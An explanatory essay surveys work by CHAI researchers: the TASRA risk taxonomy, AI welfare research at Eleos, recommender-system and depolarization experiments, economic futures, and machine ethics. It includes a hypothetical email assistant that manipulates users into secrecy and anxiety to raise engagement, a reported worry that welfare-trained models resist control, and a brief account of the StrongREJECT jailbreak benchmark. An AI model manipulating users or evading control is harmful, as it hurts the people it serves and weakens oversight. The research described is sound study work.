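Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, placed these arguments in a wider classification of the ways AI could harm society. They sorted the risks by who is accountable. The first question is whether a single group created the technology. If so, they ask whether that group expected a large effect on society, then whether it expected harm, whether it intended harm, and finally whether it was acting for a state. The answers lead to six types:

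1. Diffusion of responsibility: no single group is accountable for the technology.
2. Bigger than expected: the creators didn't expect much effect on society.
3. Worse than expected: they expected a large effect but not a harmful one.
4. Willful indifference: they expected harm as a side effect and went ahead.
5. Criminal weaponization: they intended harm and weren't acting for a state.
6. State weaponization: they intended harm on behalf of a state.

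The Production Web is again an example of the first type. For the third, Critch and Russell imagine a company with over a billion users that offers an AI email assistant, which suggests replies and privately explains them. When Julia invites a user to a party at eight, the assistant suggests arriving at nine and advises against mentioning an earlier plan with Kevin because Julia might be jealous. The software learns from whether people send its suggestions, and they send more of them when it makes them nervous, so it gradually teaches people to keep secrets and fear giving offense. After some years, much of the population is anxious and distrustful, although nobody at the company wanted this. A simple survey of how users felt might have revealed the problem. Jonathan Stray studies a similar problem in recommender systems.

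In theory the categories cover every case, but one example of the fifth may not fit it. The category depends on whether the creators intend harm, and the example is a delivery drone that somebody else adapts to carry explosives. If the drone's maker meant no harm, the questions lead to one of the earlier types. This matters to regulators because the maker and the attacker need different rules.

The paper also shows how far Russell had come to share Critch's concerns. Russell's 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, had used one human and one machine as a model for humanity and all its machines. In the paper, he and Critch wrote that "this monolithic view of AI technology is not enough". They still thought assistance games could discourage a machine from deceiving its user. But the simplest versions of these games don't account for a machine that changes what people want, and serving one person well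 doesn't ensure a good result for society.

Critch and Russell proposed regulating algorithms the way governments regulate food and drugs, a proposal similar to one Nitzberg, Groth and Russell had made in 2019. They also wanted one or more institutions to monitor computing and communications across the world, so that people would notice if automated companies began to form a closed loop. Such an institution would hold a great deal of power, and they left open whether it should be a government agency, an international organization or something else. To reduce the risk of war, they suggested AI mediators and shared control of powerful systems. They acknowledged that these arrangements could have the same problem as the cake example, where a deal looks good to both sides beforehand but treats one of them badly over time.

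### The move into healthcare

Critch gave his reasons for working in healthcare in an October 2024 forum post, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. The work fits his earlier argument in at least one way, because a healthcare company earns money by treating people, while the firms in the Production Web eventually don't need human customers. But healthcare companies compete too, and by the logic of his 2021 post, one well-meaning company can't do much about the competitive pressure on all the others.

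## What have Rosie Campbell, Jonathan Stray and other CHAI staff worked on and argued?

Andrew Critch's colleagues on the CHAI staff mostly worked on more immediate problems than human extinction. Jonathan Stray's work at the center has focused on the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Rosie Campbell handled CHAI's administration, and she published nearly all of her views after she left.

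### Rosie Campbell after CHAI

Campbell was worried about AI before she came to Berkeley. In a profile for a writing fellowship, the Roots of Progress Institute's *Rosie Campbell*, she says she left research engineering in 2017 because she thought AI would transform society and that the results could be wonderful or catastrophic.

According to her *Speaker Bio*, Campbell became head of safety-critical AI at the Partnership on AI and concentrated on responsible publication, which concerns how to release research that other people could misuse. Open publication lets scientists check a result and build defenses against it, but nobody can take back a method once it is public. In May 2021 the Partnership recommended mild measures that a company in a hurry can ignore. It asked researchers to discuss possible harms in their papers, laboratories to consider those harms early in a project, and conferences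 to set up a separate review for risky work.

Campbell joined OpenAI in mid-2021. She first helped set up safety policies for the service through which outside developers use OpenAI's models. She later moved to policy research, where she worked closely with Miles Brundage and led a team called Policy Frontiers. Her subjects included tests for dangerous abilities, rules for AI agents and the possibility that AI systems are sentient.

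Brundage led the group that advised OpenAI on how ready the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence. He announced his departure in October 2024 after more than six years, and OpenAI then dissolved his team. Fortune (2024) reported his complaint that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research.

Campbell resigned soon afterwards and published the message she had sent to colleagues. She wrote that with Brundage gone and the team dissolved, she could pursue safe and beneficial AI more effectively from outside OpenAI. She no longer saw a place there for her kind of work, and she was "unsettled" by changes over the previous year or so and by the loss of many people who had shaped the company's culture. Futurism fairly reported that Brundage's exit prompted her decision, though her message shows that her doubts began earlier.

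She left her colleagues some advice:

- OpenAI's mission is to make sure that general AI benefits humanity, and building it is only part of that.
- The current approach to safety may not be enough for the much more powerful systems that could arrive within the decade.
- People should try to say true things even when they are inconvenient.
- They should act with the seriousness that the technology deserves, since it is unlike other products.

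PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* compared the departing safety staff to people leaving a ship in a dinghy. Campbell's own message was milder. She thanked OpenAI for supporting unusual policy research and didn't accuse it of any particular safety failure. Still, her advice about safety was a warning from someone who had worked on the company's policies for more than three years. OpenAI does not seem to have replied publicly.

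### AI welfare

In the same post, Campbell listed questions she wanted to explore next, including what to do about AI systems that might be sentient and how to cooperate with systems that have something like goals. She is now managing director of Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious or have interests that matter morally. MATS's *Rosie Campbell (Eleos)* describes plans to hold a workshop on AI personhood with legal experts and to build closer relations with the leading AI companies. It also credits an earlier working group with shaping some of the first steps that companies such as Anthropic took on AI welfare.

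Eleos's best-known research so far is an outside evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 4 in spring 2025. Eleos and Anthropic interviewed the model and ran experiments on its behavior, looking for signs of what it prefers. Campbell and her colleague Robert Long presented the work at a July 2025 event. In its announcement, NYU (2025) wrote that both organizations stressed that nobody should take the evidence at face value. This caution is necessary because a language model learns to talk about feelings from human writing and its developer trains it on how to describe itself, so it could report preferences whether or not it has any. Experiments on what a model chooses avoid part of this problem, but the same training also shapes those choices. In early 2026 Campbell gave a talk on how to study AI welfare empirically at EA Global, a conference for people interested in effective charity.

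That September, nearly 300 people attended Eleos's second conference on the subject, in Berkeley. Ford (2026) reports in *What should AI be to us?* that nobody in an informal poll there denied that current AI systems might have experiences. The result mostly reflects who chooses to attend such a conference.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, holds nearly the opposite view. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) argued that AI systems have no feelings, and that training a model to think it may deserve moral consideration will make it much harder to control. He was criticizing Anthropic's training, but his objection also applies to Eleos, which wants to influence what such companies do. According to Ford, some researchers reply that a system with no grievance has less reason to rebel.

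Suleyman is more certain about consciousness than anyone can be now. His worry about control is better founded, because it would apply even if he were wrong about consciousness. But it concerns what companies tell their models during training, and Eleos could study welfare without recommending that companies tell their models anything.

Campbell's present work also raises the question of whether AI systems could have interests of their own. CHAI's assistance games don't account for such interests, so the model would need to change if some systems turn out to have them.

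### Recommender systems and the wrong objective

Stray was writing about personalized news by 2012, when he argued that people should see stories that interest them, that will affect them, or that they can do something about. At CHAI he studies recommender systems, the software that selects which posts, videos or products each person sees.

A social media recommender usually starts with a large pool of posts and predicts how a given user will react to each. It combines the predictions into a score and shows the highest-scoring posts first. Suppose a platform counts a click as 1 point and a share as 5. A calm article with a 20% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a share scores 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. An angry post with a 15% chance of a click and a 6% chance of a share scores 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45, so it ranks above the article even though the user is less likely to click on it. The score doesn't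 measure whether the user would be glad to have seen a post.

This is why CHAI treats recommenders as a present-day example of its central problem. The platform has given a machine a fixed objective, engagement, that only roughly matches what people want, and the machine pursues it for billions of users. Russell argued in *Human Compatible* that a system rewarded for clicks can also succeed by changing people, since users with more extreme tastes may be easier to predict. The mismatch between engagement and what people want is well documented, and several studies have found that hostile or moralizing posts attract more engagement. Evidence that recommenders change people's politics is much weaker. Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election found no effect on polarization from showing posts in chronological order or limiting reshares.

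Stray's proposals start with what recommender systems optimize. In 2022 he and many co-authors published *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, which looks at how platforms could define and measure values such as well-being, and ask users what they want instead of inferring it from clicks. The same year, in *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize*, he proposed that platforms regularly survey users about their feelings toward political opponents. Engineers could use the answers to judge new features, and perhaps include the answers in what the algorithm optimizes, so that it doesn't create conflict as a side effect.

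Democracies need disagreement, so he wants to make political conflict less destructive rather than remove it, an aim he takes from peacebuilding. He also warned that simply showing people more of the other side can make matters worse, since the posts they see may be the other side's most insulting ones.

### The Supreme Court brief

In January 2023 Stray joined a brief to the US Supreme Court in *Gonzalez v. Google*. Relatives of people killed in Islamic State attacks had sued Google because YouTube hosted the group's videos and recommended them to users. The question, according to the Knight Institute's *Gonzalez v. Google LLC*, was whether Section 230 protects a platform's recommendations. That 1996 law bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post on it.

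The Center for Democracy & Technology (2023) wrote the brief with Stray and five other technologists in support of Google. They argued that no technical line separates displaying a post from recommending it. Every service has more material than it can show, so it must select and order some of it, as a newspaper editor does when choosing the front page. A search engine that didn't rank its results would be almost useless. They also argued that if ranking exposed companies to lawsuits, the companies would avoid trying new algorithms and remove lawful speech to be safe.

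The last point mattered most to CHAI, which wants platforms to try new algorithms. CHAI's website notice *Brief of Center for Democracy and Technology and 6 Technologies* (2023) adds that a platform's liability should depend on whether it contributed to harm, whatever type of algorithm it used.

This fits awkwardly with the brief. If ranking is part of publishing and Section 230 protects publishing, then a platform whose ranking contributes to harm will often escape liability too. The Center for Democracy & Technology and its co-signers named exceptions, such as cases where a company helped create the illegal material, and pointed to privacy and antitrust law, but none of these is a general rule of liability for harmful effects. The brief argues against one bad rule more convincingly than it argues for the rule CHAI wanted.

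In May 2023, the Court ruled in a related case against Twitter that similar claims failed under the anti-terrorism law itself. It then sent *Gonzalez* back to the lower court without deciding what Section 230 covers.

### Testing other ways to rank posts

Stray's largest project is an experiment on whether a different ranking algorithm can reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans. It began as a contest in which CHAI offered $60,000 in prizes for new algorithms. CHAI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024) estimated that recruiting and paying participants would cost about $50,000 per test. Judges chose eight finalists from 21 entries, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge newsletter. Three entries reached the final experiment, and the organizers added two algorithms of their own.

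Stray, Baker and colleagues reported the results in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026). The co-authors include CHAI's engineer Ian Baker and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had worked on the off-switch game.

The team didn't need the platforms' permission because participants installed a browser extension that changed their feeds. Before the top 30 to 50 posts on Facebook, X or Reddit appeared, the extension sent them to the team's server, which reordered, removed or added posts and returned the new feed. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, through the US presidential election. The team randomly assigned people to their usual feeds or to one of five algorithms, and the final sample had 9,386 people.

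The main outcome was affective polarization, meaning how much more people like their own party's supporters than the other party's. One measure is a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, on which someone who rates their own side at 75 and the other at 25 has a gap of 50. The team compared how answers changed in the treated and control groups, so that the effect of the election would cancel out. The table shows effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary.

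| Algorithm | What it did to the feed | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals took typically conservative positions, or the reverse | Not significant |
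| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

Across all five algorithms, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations and the thermometer gap by about 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues point out that the US gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year for decades, so the drop equals about two and a half years of growth. Trust in people generally rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The team found no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. Add News was originally meant to improve people's knowledge of the news, but it did not.

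The fall in polarization is plausible but not certain. It was one of ten main outcomes that the team had registered in advance, and it only just met the usual standard of a 5% chance of a false alarm. With ten independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%. All five algorithms pointed toward less polarization, but the team compared them all with the same control group, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Two earlier experiments provide better support. One changed people's feeds on X for ten days and reduced the gap by 2.1 points. In the other, people subscribed to news outlets from the opposing side on Facebook, and the gap fell by about one point.

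The benefit of the change is also debatable. People felt warmer toward the other party but cooler toward their own, and a person who came to dislike both equally would count as having no polarization. Some political scientists doubt that affective polarization contributes much to political violence, and the lack of any effect on support for violence is no evidence against their view.

The subtitle's claim of less polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement" is only partly right. Time on X rose by about 19 seconds a day, but fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit. These changes are small, but the result for X shows that a platform's existing algorithm isn't always the best one, even for its own business. The team says in the project newsletter's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it doesn't know why X differed.

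Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, most clearly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. This is awkward for a CHAI project, because these algorithms promote what researchers think is good for society instead of learning what each user wants. Critch and Russell had warned that these two aims could conflict, and here they did, slightly. Stray's approach still needs a way to decide who balances the two.

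Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such an algorithm for everyone, partly because the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. They also argue that less polarized users tend to share less polarizing posts, and that politicians and journalists might change their style to suit a new ranking. These arguments are reasonable, but the experiment couldn't test them. Creators might also learn to write posts that the software rates as constructive when they aren't. The sample was limited too, since about 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey.

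Several members of the team are now building GreenEarth, free software that would let users of Bluesky, a smaller social network, choose or design feeds of this kind. Users would pick the algorithm themselves, which partly answers the question of who decides, though the people who choose a depolarizing feed may be the ones who need it least.

### Caroline Jeanmaire and a world with less work

Jeanmaire's main project at CHAI was about the economy after machines can do most jobs. In April 2020 she and Russell held the first of a series of online workshops with the World Economic Forum's Global AI Council. According to CHAI's *Professor Stuart Russell and Caroline Jeanmaire Organize Virtual Workshop* (2020), they brought together AI specialists, economists and science fiction writers, with funding from Open Philanthropy. The science fiction writers were there to help policymakers imagine such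 an economy, since no country has had one yet.

The result was the World Economic Forum's *Positive AI Economic Futures* (November 2021), which draws on workshops and interviews with more than 150 people. Jeanmaire left CHAI that year for a doctorate at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, which lists her among the report's contributors.

The report describes six futures that its contributors would welcome. In the first, countries share the gains from AI widely. In the second, large companies build AI for the public good without holding too much power. In the third, workers retrain and move easily into new jobs. In the fourth, society limits automation to keep human work in demand. In the fifth, machines take over the dull and dangerous tasks, leaving people with better jobs. In the sixth, people live on a basic income and find meaning in unpaid activities.

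These futures partly conflict, since taxing automation to protect jobs works against freeing people from having to work. The report is more useful for showing this choice than for settling it. It also assumes that people stay in control, which they don't in Critch's Production Web. Even so, in 2020 Jeanmaire and Russell were already planning for machines far more capable than the narrow AI that Mark Nitzberg emphasized that year.

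### Justin Svegliato and machines that follow an ethical theory

Svegliato did his best-known work on machine ethics shortly before joining CHAI. In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), he, Samer Nashed and Shlomo Zilberstein separated a machine's task from its ethics. The developer writes an ethical theory as a constraint, and the machine looks for the best plan for the task that the constraint allows. A self-driving car, for example, might look for the fastest route that never breaks a duty to slow down near pedestrians. They call the difference between this route and the fastest one overall the "price of morality". They tried the method in driving simulations with versions of divine command theory, virtue ethics and a theory of competing duties. A developer can change the theory without rewriting the task, but somebody still has to choose a theory and state it exactly,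 and a mistake there gives the machine another badly specified objective. At CHAI, Svegliato has worked more on language models. He and his co-authors wrote *StrongREJECT* (2024), a test of "jailbreaks", which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training. They found that many published jailbreaks were less dangerous than they had seemed, because the models answered the forbidden questions but often answered them badly.
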